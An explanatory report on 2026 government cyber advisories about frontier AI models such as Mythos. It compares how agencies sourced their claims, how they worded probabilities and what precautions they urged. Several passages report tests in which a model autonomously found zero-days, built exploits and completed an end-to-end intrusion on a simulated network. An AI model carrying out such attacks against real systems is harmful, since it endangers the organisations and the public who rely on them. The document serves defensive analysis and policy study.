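# Government cyber advisories on frontier AI: warnings issued before misuse is seen

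## What a cyber advisory is and what evidence normally lies behind it

A cyber advisory is a public notice in which a government agency tells organisations about a danger to their computer systems and what to do about it. In 2026, agencies in several countries issued advisories about frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) published one of them, *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models*, on 15 April. The agency wrote that such models could reportedly cut the time needed to find a software flaw and build an attack on it from months to hours. It added that there were "no indications that such capabilities are being misused or abused at this point", and then listed many precautions.

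An agency usually publishes an advisory because an attack has happened, and bases it on what investigators found. Singapore had no such attack to investigate. It was worried about Mythos, a model that the US company Anthropic had previewed shortly before the advisory. Tan Kiat How, a minister, said the government had no direct access to the model, according to The Online Citizen's *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate* (2026). The warning was therefore based on what other people had reported.

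### Vulnerability, exploit, zero-day and patch

Suppose a firm's staff log in from home through an outside supplier's program, and a mistake in the program's code lets someone skip the password check under one rare condition. The mistake is a vulnerability, and code that reliably triggers the condition is an exploit. If attackers use the exploit before the supplier has a fix, the vulnerability is a zero-day, and the firm can do little except take the login page off the internet or watch it closely. The update that corrects the mistake is a patch, which protects the firm only once it is installed.

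The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls a vulnerability "known", or n-day, once the supplier has issued a fix. To exploit it, attackers have to find systems whose owners have not installed the fix. In its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC said the time between disclosure and exploitation had fallen to days, and it expected AI to shorten it further.

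A model that is good at reading code could therefore help an attacker in two ways, by finding zero-days and by turning published flaws into exploits before most firms have patched. It could help the supplier just as much. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) pointed out in April that the models find existing vulnerabilities rather than create new ones, and it expected suppliers to release patches more often as a result. The firm in the example would have more patching to do in the meantime but would end up safer.

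### Who publishes what, and who must obey

National cyber agencies collect and share information about attacks and flaws. In *Cyber Threats and Advisories*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes its job as tracking and sharing information about current risks, and supplying resources and good practice to businesses and government bodies. Several of its foreign counterparts are part of signals intelligence agencies: the UK's NCSC is in GCHQ, the Australian Cyber Security Centre is in ASD, and New Zealand's NCSC is in the Government Communications Security Bureau. These counterparts can draw on secret material, which their readers cannot check.

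Much of what these agencies publish is advice. In a 2026 joint statement on frontier AI, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury called the NCSC the UK's "technical cyber authority" and referred firms to its publications, but the regulators still supervise those firms. France's agency, ANSSI, is itself partly a regulator. Its *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) lists supervising compliance with certain European and national rules among its tasks.

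The documents differ in length, evidence and force. CISA's *Cybersecurity Alerts & Advisories* defines the types that the agency uses. An alert is a concise summary, for instance of a supplier's published fixes for its products. An advisory is an in-depth report on a specific issue, often with the attackers' methods, technical traces and countermeasures. Guidance is more general advice on practice and need not follow any event. New Zealand's NCSC used the label "guidance" in April 2026 for *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence*, written for senior leaders and network defenders.

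A threat assessment is a forecast. NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) combined classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources into judgements about the next two years. It also stated its assumptions, including that no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" would occur in that time. A joint statement is a short message signed by several agencies. The heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a three-page statement for boards and executives. None of these documents is binding, though a regulator or an insurer may later ask a company why it ignored one.

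CISA can also issue directives, which, unlike advisories, are binding. Its *Cybersecurity Governance* explains that "binding operational directives" and "emergency directives" require action from certain US federal civilian agencies. They do not apply to national security systems or to some systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) used this power to make federal agencies fix high-risk vulnerabilities within set times, while letting lower-risk ones wait. Contractors have to comply only if their contract requires it, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Everyone else may treat the directive as a useful model.

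The directive ranks flaws partly by whether attackers have already exploited them. In its announcement, CISA mentions AI only as something that "may further narrow" the time between a patch and its exploitation. But governments can also impose requirements before they observe attacks. In May 2026, the Australian Government issued a "Policy Advisory" on frontier AI, telling its own departments and agencies that they "must" protect themselves appropriately and describing the new models as an "anticipated" step change. A document's force depends less on its title than on whom the agency is addressing and what power it has over them.

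### Ordinary and precautionary advisories

On 29 August 2024 CISA, the FBI and two partner bodies released an advisory on RansomHub, a ransomware operation. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. CISA's notice, which appears in NASCUS's *CyberSecurity Resources & Updates*, gave network defenders the attackers' methods and "indicators of compromise", which are traces of an intrusion, such as the address of a server the attackers control or the digital fingerprint of a file they plant.

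Such traces come from investigations. The FBI and the Australian Cyber Security Centre gathered those in a 2023 advisory on BianLian, a group that steals data and extorts its owners, from their own investigations up to March of that year, according to CISA's summary in Castbox's *CISA Cybersecurity Alerts*. Other ordinary advisories concern a flaw in a named product. A defender can act on either kind the day it arrives, by searching the firm's records for the traces or checking whether the firm runs the product. The answer may come within hours. It also tests the advisory, because defenders soon lose interest in traces that nobody finds.

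A precautionary advisory is official guidance that an agency issues because a developer has reported a capability, or testers have measured one, before anyone has observed attackers using it. Singapore's is a clear example, since CSA named no flaw, attacker or victim. The closest it came to giving a technical indicator was to suggest that defenders watch for unusual patterns, such as an intrusion that moves faster than a human operator could. That is sensible, but defenders can't search a log for such a pattern the way they can search for a server's address. A firm can learn from the advisory what to strengthen, but not whether it has already been compromised. It has to trust the agency's judgement, and how much trust that judgement deserves depends on the evidence the agency had.

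### The ladder of evidence

Evidence about a new means of attack varies in strength. From weakest to strongest, it can be a developer's claim, an independent test, misuse somewhere in the world, misuse in the country issuing the advisory, or a measurable rise in harm.

ASD relied on the developer's claim in its first page on the subject, published on 9 April 2026, two days after Anthropic's announcement. "According to Anthropic", it wrote, Mythos had found vulnerabilities that had survived decades of human review. A developer knows its model better than anyone and can test it before outsiders have access. But it also has a product to sell and a reputation to protect, and outsiders cannot easily repeat its work.

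An independent test removes part of that worry. The Online Citizen reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, found Mythos more capable of facilitating complex attacks than other widely used tools. AISI runs some of its tests on a cyber range, a simulated computer network. A developer's claims and independent tests are both capability evidence, meaning evidence about what a model can do. They don't show whether criminals can get the model or want to use it, or whether it would work against an actively defended network.

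Misuse counts as observed once a real attacker has used AI against a real target. In February 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group described malicious programs that called on Google's own Gemini models while running and had them write code for specific tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026). A national agency may have no misuse to report on its own territory even while companies abroad are documenting cases. Eight days before the SiliconANGLE article, ANSSI (2026) published a report on AI in cyberattacks and stated that it knew of no such attack to date.

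A report of "no indications" of AI misuse is weak evidence that none has happened, because misuse may have happened without anyone being able to notice. Exploits aren't labelled with their author, so a victim who finds one after an attack usually can't tell whether a model helped write it.

The top rung of evidence is a measurable rise in harm, meaning more break-ins or costlier ones. The NCSC wrote in its January 2024 assessment that growth in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber operations would indicate that attackers had used AI effectively. But attacks can also increase for reasons unrelated to AI, so other evidence would have to link a rise to the models. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, in early November 2026, suppliers were fixing vulnerabilities in record numbers but experts had not observed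 a corresponding rise in exploitation.

Evidence of misuse can be stronger for one AI capability than for another, so some official statements that seem to contradict each other can both be true. The NCSC judged as early as January 2024 that attackers of every type were already using AI to some degree, for instance to write more convincing fraudulent emails. CSA's "no indications" in April 2026 referred only to the reported ability of the newest models to find flaws and build exploits within hours. Whether attackers are "using AI" therefore depends on which use is meant.

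### The probability yardstick

UK intelligence analysts use a fixed set of phrases to express uncertainty in their forecasts. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the scale, called the PHIA Probability Yardstick after the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. Defence Intelligence uses the same phrases in its public updates on the war in Ukraine, and the NCSC uses them for every judgement in its assessments.

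| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use words because most of their judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more exact than it is. The ranges limit what each word can mean. There are gaps between them, and none includes 50%, so an analyst has to decide whether something is more or less likely than not.

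Some of the phrases are easy to misread. In May 2025 the NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" up to 2027. On the scale that means a chance of about one in four to one in three, which is far from negligible. The NCSC also saw a "realistic possibility" (40% to 50%) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. That estimate assumed that defences would lag or stay as they were, so it doesn't apply if organisations take the advice.

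Analysts can rate their analytical confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, separately from the probability they give it. The rating depends on the quality of their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and fast-changing the subject is. Readers can use the rating to see which of two "likely" judgements new information could more easily overturn. The NCSC published its 2024 and 2025 assessments of AI without such ratings, although AI is changing very quickly.

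The yardstick covers UK assessments and little else in this field. CISA's "may further narrow" has no probability range attached, and the UK guidance gives a similar phrase, "Y might happen", as an example of what the scale should prevent. Even the NCSC uses the scale less strictly outside its formal assessments. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that an NCSC blog post of December 2026 called it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of UK company networks, though of the two terms only "likely" is on the scale.

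### The main warnings, January 2024 to December 2026

- 24 January 2024, UK: the NCSC's assessment of AI and the cyber threat over the next two years.
- 7 May 2025, UK: the NCSC's assessment of the period to 2027.
- 4 February 2026, France: ANSSI's report on AI in cyberattacks.
- 9 April 2026, Australia: ASD's first page on frontier models after the Mythos announcement.
- 15 April 2026, Singapore: CSA's advisory on frontier AI models.
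- 23 April 2026, New Zealand: guidance from New Zealand's NCSC for leaders and network defenders.
- 30 April 2026, Australia: an update from ASD (2026) on what the new models can and cannot do.
- May 2026, Australia: Policy Advisory 001-2026 for government entities.
- 10 June 2026, US: CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on security updates.
- 18 June 2026, New Zealand: New Zealand's NCSC's *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance on managing vulnerabilities.
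- 22 June 2026, Five Eyes: the joint statement to business leaders.
- 5 August 2026, Australia: a page from ASD (2026) on the threats that frontier models present and what they mean for cyber security operations.
- 3 November 2026, UK: the NCSC's annual review and, at about the same time, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), an assessment of the period to 2028.
- 1 December 2026, UK: NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a blog post.

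## What the advisories on frontier AI say

Most of the 2026 advisories on frontier AI stem from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos on 7 April. Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public, but offered it to selected companies through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in widely used software. ASD (2026) published a page two days later. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued a statement on 13 April, which RTÉ covered in *Irish cybersecurity watchdog issues update on new Anthropic AI model*. Singapore's CSA was next, followed by the Isle of Man's Cyber Security Centre (CSC), which published two pages, including *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Statement* (2026). New Zealand's NCSC followed a week later.

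CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, rated its 26 April advisory "high-severity", according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags 'high-severity' AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). California's Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC) published *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin for the state's public bodies, on 28 April. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's guidance, *Frontier artificial intelligence*, also dates from April, judging by a list of links in *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from OSFI, Canada's banking regulator.

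The exception is France, where ANSSI published *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026) two months before the Mythos announcement. It shows what one agency was willing to write beforehand. By June the tone had changed elsewhere too, in both the second guidance from New Zealand's NCSC and the joint statement by the Five Eyes cyber security agencies.

| Text | Source given for the capability | Misuse | Model named | Time given | Addressed to | Notable request |
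|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSSI, 4 Feb | Research and company reports, with references | No known AI-led attack on French targets | Several, including ChatGPT and Gemini | Near-full automation plausible in the "short or medium term" | No stated audience | Reassess the threat regularly |
| ASD, 9 Apr | Anthropic | Not mentioned | Mythos | None | Businesses of all sizes, government | Patch every day |
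| Ireland's NCSC, 13 Apr | Anthropic's technical material | No sign that attackers have a comparable capability | Mythos | More flaws disclosed over "coming months" | Organisations, AI developers | Restrict release of dangerous models |
| CSA Singapore, 15 Apr | "Reportedly" | "No indications" | None | None | Organisations | Fix serious flaws on internet-facing systems |
| Isle of Man's CSC, 16 Apr | Anthropic | "No immediate threat" | Mythos | More flaws disclosed over "coming months" | Business leaders, technical teams | Board ownership of cyber risk |
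| NCSC New Zealand, 23 Apr | Anthropic | No cases mentioned | Mythos | None | Senior leaders, network defenders | Question the security team |
| CERT-In, 26 Apr, in Zee Business | None reported | AI speeds up attacks | Mythos, GPT-5.5 | "Near future" | Firms, small businesses, individuals | Fix critical flaws within 24 hours |
| Cal-CSIC, 28 Apr | Anthropic in places, no source in others | Attackers "increasingly use" such models | Mythos | None for the threat | State public sector | Shorten patching within 30 to 90 days |
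| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, Apr | Mostly none | Attackers "can use" public models | Mythos | None | Organisations, critical infrastructure | Prepare to run disconnected |
| ASD, 30 Apr | AISI, Mozilla, other researchers | Not mentioned | Mythos, GPT-5.5 | None | As on 9 April | Use AI for defence |
| NCSC New Zealand, 18 June | "Industry reporting" | Attackers increasingly use AI to exploit flaws | None | None | Network defenders | Assume compromise |
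| Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 22 June | None | Adversaries "already using AI" | None | "Months" | Boards and executives | Treat the basics as urgent |

### The source of the claims

In early April, almost everything an agency could write about Mythos came from Anthropic. ASD and New Zealand's NCSC attributed the information to the company, writing "According to Anthropic" and "Anthropic says" respectively. Singapore's CSA wrote only "reportedly", so its readers could not identify the source.

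Agencies tended to drop such qualifiers later in a text. Cal-CSIC's summary used "Anthropic reports" and added that the model had shown its abilities "under controlled conditions". Further on, Cal-CSIC stated, without giving a source or conditions, that Mythos could autonomously discover and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers. It also took one of Anthropic's descriptions of the model from the security company Palo Alto Networks rather than from Anthropic, and dated the preview's release to 14 April, a week after the actual date. New Zealand's NCSC dropped the attribution within two sentences in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, part of its quarterly reporting. It credited Anthropic with the claim that Mythos turns zero-days into working exploits, then stated as fact that the model had "already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities", a figure that also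 came from Anthropic.

Canada's agency made the strongest claim, writing in its April guidance that Mythos had "displayed unprecedented capabilities" in finding flaws, generating zero-day exploits and orchestrating multi-stage attacks. It cited no source. It may have had more evidence than it showed, because in June the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) disclosed that it takes part in Project Glasswing. Readers of the April guidance could not have known this, and could not tell whether the claim was the agency's own finding or came from a company's announcement.

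The agencies also issued their warnings less independently than their number suggests. The Irish agency told organisations to expect "accelerated vulnerability disclosure over coming months" and to "prioritise patching discipline", and three days later the Isle of Man's CSC gave the same advice in nearly the same words. Singapore's longer-term measures appear under headings that closely follow those ASD had used six days earlier. A small agency has good reason to borrow from a larger one, but it can repeat a claim that is out of date. The Irish agency had described Mythos as unavailable for independent testing. The CSC wrote that nobody had yet evaluated the model independently, although AISI had published its assessment on 13 April.

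### What the agencies said about misuse

Singapore, Ireland and the Isle of Man all reassured their readers in April, but about different things. Singapore's CSA said it had seen no signs of misuse. Ireland's NCSC saw no indication that attackers had "a comparable autonomous vulnerability discovery capability", and concluded that defenders had the advantage for the time being. The Isle of Man's CSC said there was "no immediate threat", which is a broader claim than either because it concerns the danger itself. The only support its statement gives is that Anthropic had not released the model.

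The Irish claim became outdated fastest, and within a month it was much less reassuring. Cal-CSIC's bulletin relayed reports that three people had gained unauthorised access to Mythos through an outside supplier's systems, access that Anthropic said it had revoked. ASD (2026) wrote in its update that researchers had reproduced many of the model's discovery techniques with inexpensive open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Reproducing a technique falls some way short of having a comparable autonomous system, so the Irish statement may have remained literally true for a while.

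ANSSI worded its denial more carefully, limiting it to AI-enabled attacks on French targets. It added that it had not itself identified any AI system able to perform every stage of an attack alone, and that it knew of no confirmed case in which attackers had exploited a zero-day that a generative model had found. When it described cases that others had reported, it mostly used the French conditional (*auraient utilisé*), which marks a report as unconfirmed. It also noted that attackers' progress is hard to judge from their dealings with their targets, which is a reason not to rely on its lack of findings.

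Even so, ANSSI mentioned on the same page that its investigators had several times found websites that appeared to be AI-generated, which attackers used to host malicious files or profile visitors. By an attack "with AI", ANSSI must therefore have meant more than one in which AI produced some of the material, but it did not say what else was required.

Later advisories said attackers were already misusing AI, which earlier ones had denied. In April, New Zealand's NCSC described only what malicious actors could do with newly found flaws. Eight weeks later it told network defenders, without citing a case, that threat actors "are increasingly using AI to discover and exploit vulnerabilities", and that organisations should assume they will be compromised. CERT-In (2026) opened its blueprint of 25 May with a very similar sentence.

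Cal-CSIC made the strongest claim, in passing, when it introduced its advice on defensive tools by saying that attackers "increasingly use advanced AI models, like Claude Mythos, to scale cyberattacks". The only outsider access it had described was the incident that Anthropic had closed, and it did not link that incident to any attack. The sentence is probably loosely drafted, with "like" meaning "of the same general kind", but a city's IT manager could reasonably take it to mean that criminals were using Mythos.

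### Singapore's advisory, line by line

CSA's advisory is more careful at the start than in its list of measures. In the summary, CSA hedged its claim about months and hours with "can reportedly" and wrote that attackers "could" misuse the models, then said there was no sign that they had. In the description of the models that follows, CSA dropped "reportedly" and wrote that the systems "are capable of" analysing large codebases and detecting subtle flaws. It kept the qualifier "in controlled environments" for one ability, reasoning about whether a flaw is exploitable.

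CSA then listed eighteen measures, six immediate and twelve longer-term. It justified ten of the longer-term measures by citing how AI helps attackers. On patching, it wrote that "AI-powered attacks can weaponise newly disclosed vulnerabilities within hours of publication." It also wrote that AI-enhanced attacks "can rapidly pivot through networks", in the measure on network segmentation, and that they can move "at machine speed", in the one on access management.

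Whether this contradicts the denial depends on what "can" means here. It may mean that such attacks would be possible if criminals got hold of the models, which fits the summary. It may also mean that such attacks exist and behave this way, as in "wasps can sting more than once". An engineer who reads only the measures will probably take it in the second sense, because nothing in the list suggests a hypothetical. CSA might have kept to "could", which it had used in the summary.

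The wording is partly defensible. Before Mythos existed, attackers were already exploiting some flaws within days of publication, so the line about patching exaggerates a known trend. For most of the eighteen measures the exaggeration hardly matters, since a serious flaw on an internet-facing system is worth repairing whoever might exploit it. It matters when a measure is expensive and the AI claim is the main reason for it. CSA asked organisations to detect and respond to stolen credentials "within minutes rather than hours", citing the speed of AI-powered attacks, though it had no indication of such attacks. For many firms, responding that fast means having staff on duty around the clock or contracting a company that does.

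CSA also did not name the model, so the advisory applied equally to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later that month. But readers who wanted to check the claim about months and hours had no announcement or test to look up.

### "The timeline is not years, it is months"

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies wrote instead for company directors with only a few minutes to spare. They said that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and would transform both attack and defence.

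The forecast gives a deadline but doesn't specify what will happen by then, so no one can score it. Judging by the sentence before it, the event could be the arrival of models that surprise the industry, or it could be the transformation of attack and defence, which would also require attackers to obtain such models and learn to use them. A company director is likely to read it as a warning that serious attacks on companies like hers will start within months. These three events could happen years apart, and different evidence would confirm each. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and 5.1 by the autumn, so the agencies were arguably right if they meant only the arrival of new models. On the director's reading, the November report of no matching rise in exploitation counts against them so far.

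Near the end, the agencies make the point more defensibly, writing that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". This is advice about how often to review a plan, and it would be sound even if the attacks came late.

The agencies also wrote that adversaries are "already using AI to move faster and more effectively". Singapore's denial concerned only the newest models, so the two statements are consistent. Two days later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security explained that attackers were using AI for more convincing phishing, voice scams and deepfake impersonation, to find and combine weaknesses, and to make complex attacks easier for less skilled people. It listed these uses alongside two of its own threat assessments, which both cover periods beginning in 2025, before Mythos. Voice scams and deepfakes don't need a frontier model. Finding and combining weaknesses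 is closer to what Mythos does, but the agency did not say which models attackers used for it.

The joint statement combines a forecast about the newest models with an observation about AI in general, and uses the same word for both. A hurried reader could easily conclude that attackers already had the transformative models. The agencies attached no probability to either claim, although the head of the UK's NCSC was among the signatories. They used "anticipated", which is not on the probability yardstick, and did not indicate whose expectation it was.

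Other agencies were more precise. Ireland's NCSC tied its forecast for the "coming months" to the number of vulnerabilities that suppliers disclose, which anyone can count. That forecast did well. ASD (2026) later noted that Microsoft's June release contained 206 fixes, the company's largest on record. In November, the UK NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure "within two years". This prediction can be shown to be wrong, although it would take an investigation to establish that a given attack was AI-powered. By 1 December, the UK's NCSC had moved to the present tense, writing that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

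### How ASD revised its account

ASD wrote about the subject more than once as the evidence improved. On 9 April, it had Anthropic's announcement and a December 2025 warning from OpenAI that OpenAI's coming models would pose a high cyber security risk. ASD called the developments "not unexpected" and did not estimate when attackers would catch up.

The update cited independent findings from AISI that Mythos was not dramatically better than earlier models at individual tasks, but was the first to chain them into a complete intrusion on a simulated company network without human help. ASD also noted that the simulated networks had no active defenders or alerting, and that the model often stalled where the network was segmented or more complex, and then needed a person to prompt it. On the defensive side, Mozilla had reported that a single Firefox release fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified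 by Mythos, none of them of a new kind. ASD concluded that the main danger was speed and scale, and that the models brought no novel techniques.

ASD also revised its view of who might have the capability. It wrote that cheap open-weight models could reproduce many of the discovery techniques, so it was "no longer safe" to assume that hostile actors would lag many months behind the frontier. Outside experts had estimated that wider availability was six to eighteen months away, according to Techzine's *Dutch government warns against controversial Anthropic Mythos model*. ASD added that most individuals probably still lacked the computing power for a frontier-level system, so the more immediate concern was organised groups with money.

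The date of this update is uncertain. The page was first published on 30 April, according to the date it lists, but on its later page ASD mentions an 8 May update on what the models "likely can, and cannot, do", which is evidently the same text. ASD may have finished it on one day and released it on the other. It responded to AISI's tests after either seventeen or twenty-five days, depending on which date is used.

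The later page, from June or after, covers the harness rather than individual models. A harness is the software around a model that plans the work, gives the model tools, checks its output and coordinates several models at once. ASD wrote that a good harness with mid-range models can match a top model, and that "it is the engineered system, not the model alone, that delivers capability". This meant defenders no longer needed access to Mythos, but ASD acknowledged that the same holds for attackers. That weakens the reassurance the Irish and Manx agencies had taken from Anthropic's decision to restrict its model. ASD thanked Anthropic, Cisco, Microsoft, OpenAI and an Australian bank for their help with the page, and four of the five harnesses it described come from those four technology companies. The description may still be accurate, but their involvement is a reason to want independent tests.

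ASD's advice barely changed over this period. In the update, ASD wrote that developments "confirm the advice provided in our initial guidance", and on the harness page it called the advice "largely unchanged". The evidence only partly confirms the advice. AISI's results gave some support to segmentation, because the model had trouble with segmented networks. AISI did not test whether daily patching stops such a model. It also did not test whether detection software does, because the simulated networks had none running. ASD's broader statement that "existing defensive controls, when properly implemented, remain an effective friction" was a reasonable expectation, but the tests had not yet shown it.

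### Old advice at a faster pace

The agencies recommended familiar security measures. "These actions are not new, but are now urgent," the Five Eyes agencies wrote above their list. In April the UK government's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* recommended the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones. ASD referred readers to its Information Security Manual and to the Essential Eight, a set of basic protections it already promoted. New Zealand's NCSC pointed to its Minimum Cyber Security Standards, and the Irish agency pointed to a framework called CyFun.

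The advisories largely recommend the same measures. They advise organisations to install patches, take systems off the internet if they don't need to be on it, divide networks so that an intruder can't move freely, require a second proof of identity at login, watch for odd behaviour and rehearse their response to a break-in. Richard Horne, head of the UK's NCSC, said in an interview reported in Manx Radio's *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* that the new models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities". If the break-ins take the same form as before, the same defences should work against them. Horne did not consider AI a national security threat at present, but he still asked for "10 times urgency".

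The advice is new mostly in the pace it calls for. CERT-In wanted critical flaws fixed within 24 hours. ASD suggested that organisations consider installing every patch, whatever its severity rating, because attackers can chain minor flaws into a serious one and the people who assign the ratings may not keep up with the number of discoveries. ASD and the Canadian agency both recommended scheduling maintenance windows more often and reconsidering how much testing a patch needs before it goes live. The Canadian agency explicitly said that organisations should shorten this testing.

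Faster patching also carries a risk. A firm that tests less will install more faulty updates, and a faulty update can do as much damage as an attack. Vincent Strubel, the director general of ANSSI, told a parliamentary inquiry on 30 April that a defective update to the dominant security product had paralysed millions of computers shortly before the Paris Olympics (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). He was arguing against dependence on a single supplier, but the example applies equally to hasty patching. Cal-CSIC acknowledged that public bodies have long patch cycles because taking their systems down can seriously affect the public. It still asked them to shorten the cycles, without saying how much disruption would be acceptable.

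Strubel doubted that faster patching could be enough. He told the inquiry that most organisations already fail to apply fixes in time, even without AI adding to the number. He wanted developers to use AI to find flaws while they write software, so that fewer reach customers, and he raised the possibility that European rules might one day require such a check before a product goes on sale. The other agencies also recommended using AI to find flaws, but mostly as one recommendation among many. New Zealand's NCSC gave the most practical advice in June. It warned that a firm using an outside AI service may be sending the supplier its source code, and advised running the tool in an isolated test environment with only the permissions it needs.

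Two agencies went beyond the usual advice. The Canadian agency told operators of critical infrastructure that they might have to work for extended periods cut off from the internet and other outside networks. It was planning on the assumption that AI-driven exploitation "may bypass preventative controls" and outpace suppliers' fixes, and did not claim that this was already happening. Stating the assumption is more honest than vaguely saying that AI "can" do these things, because operators know what they are being asked to prepare for and can decide whether it is worth the money. Ireland's NCSC addressed AI developers, praising Anthropic for restricting Mythos and writing that developers should not release potentially dangerous capabilities without safeguards and coordinated disclosure. Firms patching their own servers cannot act on this advice, but it is one of the few statements in these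 documents directed at the developers whose models create the risk.

Some advisories also suit their readers better than others. CERT-In suggested automatic updates and managed security services to small firms, which have nobody to patch by hand every day, and told individuals to verify suspicious messages. New Zealand's NCSC gave senior leaders questions to put to their staff, such as how the firm would cope if it had to patch more often. Cal-CSIC sorted its measures by whether to take them immediately, in the next 30 to 90 days, or later. Most of the other lists give little guidance on what to do first, which an organisation that has neglected the basics would need more than another list of them.

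### Agencies that held back

Some European agencies were understandably slower to take a position. Politico asked eight national agencies about Mythos, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. A spokesman for the Dutch agency told Politico that the impact of the flaws was "difficult to verify without technical details", as Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic's Spooky AI Party* reported. He was right, because Anthropic had announced thousands of serious vulnerabilities while most of the details had to stay confidential until suppliers could fix them.

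Despite its doubts, the Dutch agency told organisations that delays of "days or weeks" in patching no longer fit the threat, according to Techzine. A footnote in *Advanced AI models increase cyber risks for institutions*, from the Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, gives the title of the agency's text as "Anthropic's frontier model Mythos calls for immediate action". An agency can doubt the size of a claim and still think faster patching is worthwhile if half the claim is true. But a reader who saw only the title would not guess that the agency had doubts. The Dutch government later told parliament that the risks did not come from one specific model and that open models were approaching the same capabilities.

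Claudia Plattner, the president of the BSI, sounded more alarmed than the Dutch, though her agency had no more access to Mythos than they did. Her staff had not tested it but had learned something about how it worked by talking to its developers, according to dpa's *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). She expected "upheavals" in how organisations deal with vulnerabilities.

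ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026) pointed out that by 29 May neither ANSSI nor ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, had published an official position on Mythos. Strubel had, however, answered a question about the model a month earlier, in a hearing open to the press. He said that ANSSI had no access to Mythos and knew of it through indirect accounts, which called for some caution. He saw it more as a milestone on a path others were already following than as a break. He thought it could give a human attacker credible help in finding and exploiting flaws, but did not accept that it could carry out a whole attack on its own.

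ASD's update, dated the same day as Strubel's testimony, reported AISI's finding that Mythos had completed an intrusion from end to end. The update and the testimony conflict less than they seem to, because AISI used a simulated, undefended network, while Strubel was talking about real attacks, in which someone has to understand an unfamiliar infrastructure and decide what to do next. Still, he spoke only of indirect accounts, although an independent test was available by then.

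By September, ENISA had gained access to a model of this class, Mythos 5, but not to the newer 5.1, according to Techzine. The European Commission was working with the agency on a plan for regular access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform that the Commission hoped to have ready by the end of 2026.

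## When it makes sense to warn before an attack

Weather forecasters often have to decide whether to warn people about something that may not happen. One tool they use is the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922. Suppose a council must decide this evening whether to grit its roads. Gritting costs C whether or not ice forms. If the council doesn't grit and ice forms, the accidents and delays cost a larger amount, L.

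| | Ice forms | No ice |
|---|---|---|
| Council grits | C | C |
| Council does nothing | L | 0 |

If p is the probability of ice, doing nothing costs pL on average, while gritting costs C. The council should therefore grit when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p > C/L. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, use the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which is worth taking whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%.

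The same calculation applies to a firm that has just read an advisory on frontier AI. Suppose emergency work on its network would cost £200,000 and would prevent £4 million of damage if an AI-enabled attack came. The work is worth doing if the chance of such an attack is above 5% (£200,000 ÷ £4 million). At 3%, the work would prevent an expected loss of £120,000, which is less than it costs. The £4 million covers only the damage that the work would prevent. If the attack would do £10 million of damage in total, the other £6 million doesn't count, because the firm would lose it either way.

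Now suppose that £150,000 of the work was worth doing anyway, because it also keeps out ordinary criminals. The AI threat then has to justify only the remaining £50,000. The threshold falls to 1.25%, so at 3% the firm should go ahead.

### No-regret measures

A no-regret measure is a precaution worth taking even if the predicted attack never comes. The threshold for recommending one is therefore zero, and an agency doesn't need to know p, the probability of the attack. This suited the agencies in April 2026, which had very little evidence for estimating p. Fixing serious flaws on internet-facing systems, which Singapore advised, is one such measure.

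Cheap measures can make expensive ones look justified too. If the basic £150,000 of work would prevent £3 million of the £4 million loss by itself, the last £50,000 protects only £1 million, and the threshold for spending it is back at 5%. For many firms, dealing with stolen credentials within minutes, as CSA asks, is an expense of this sort. An agency that asks for it needs some estimate of the threat, because general good practice isn't enough to justify the expense.

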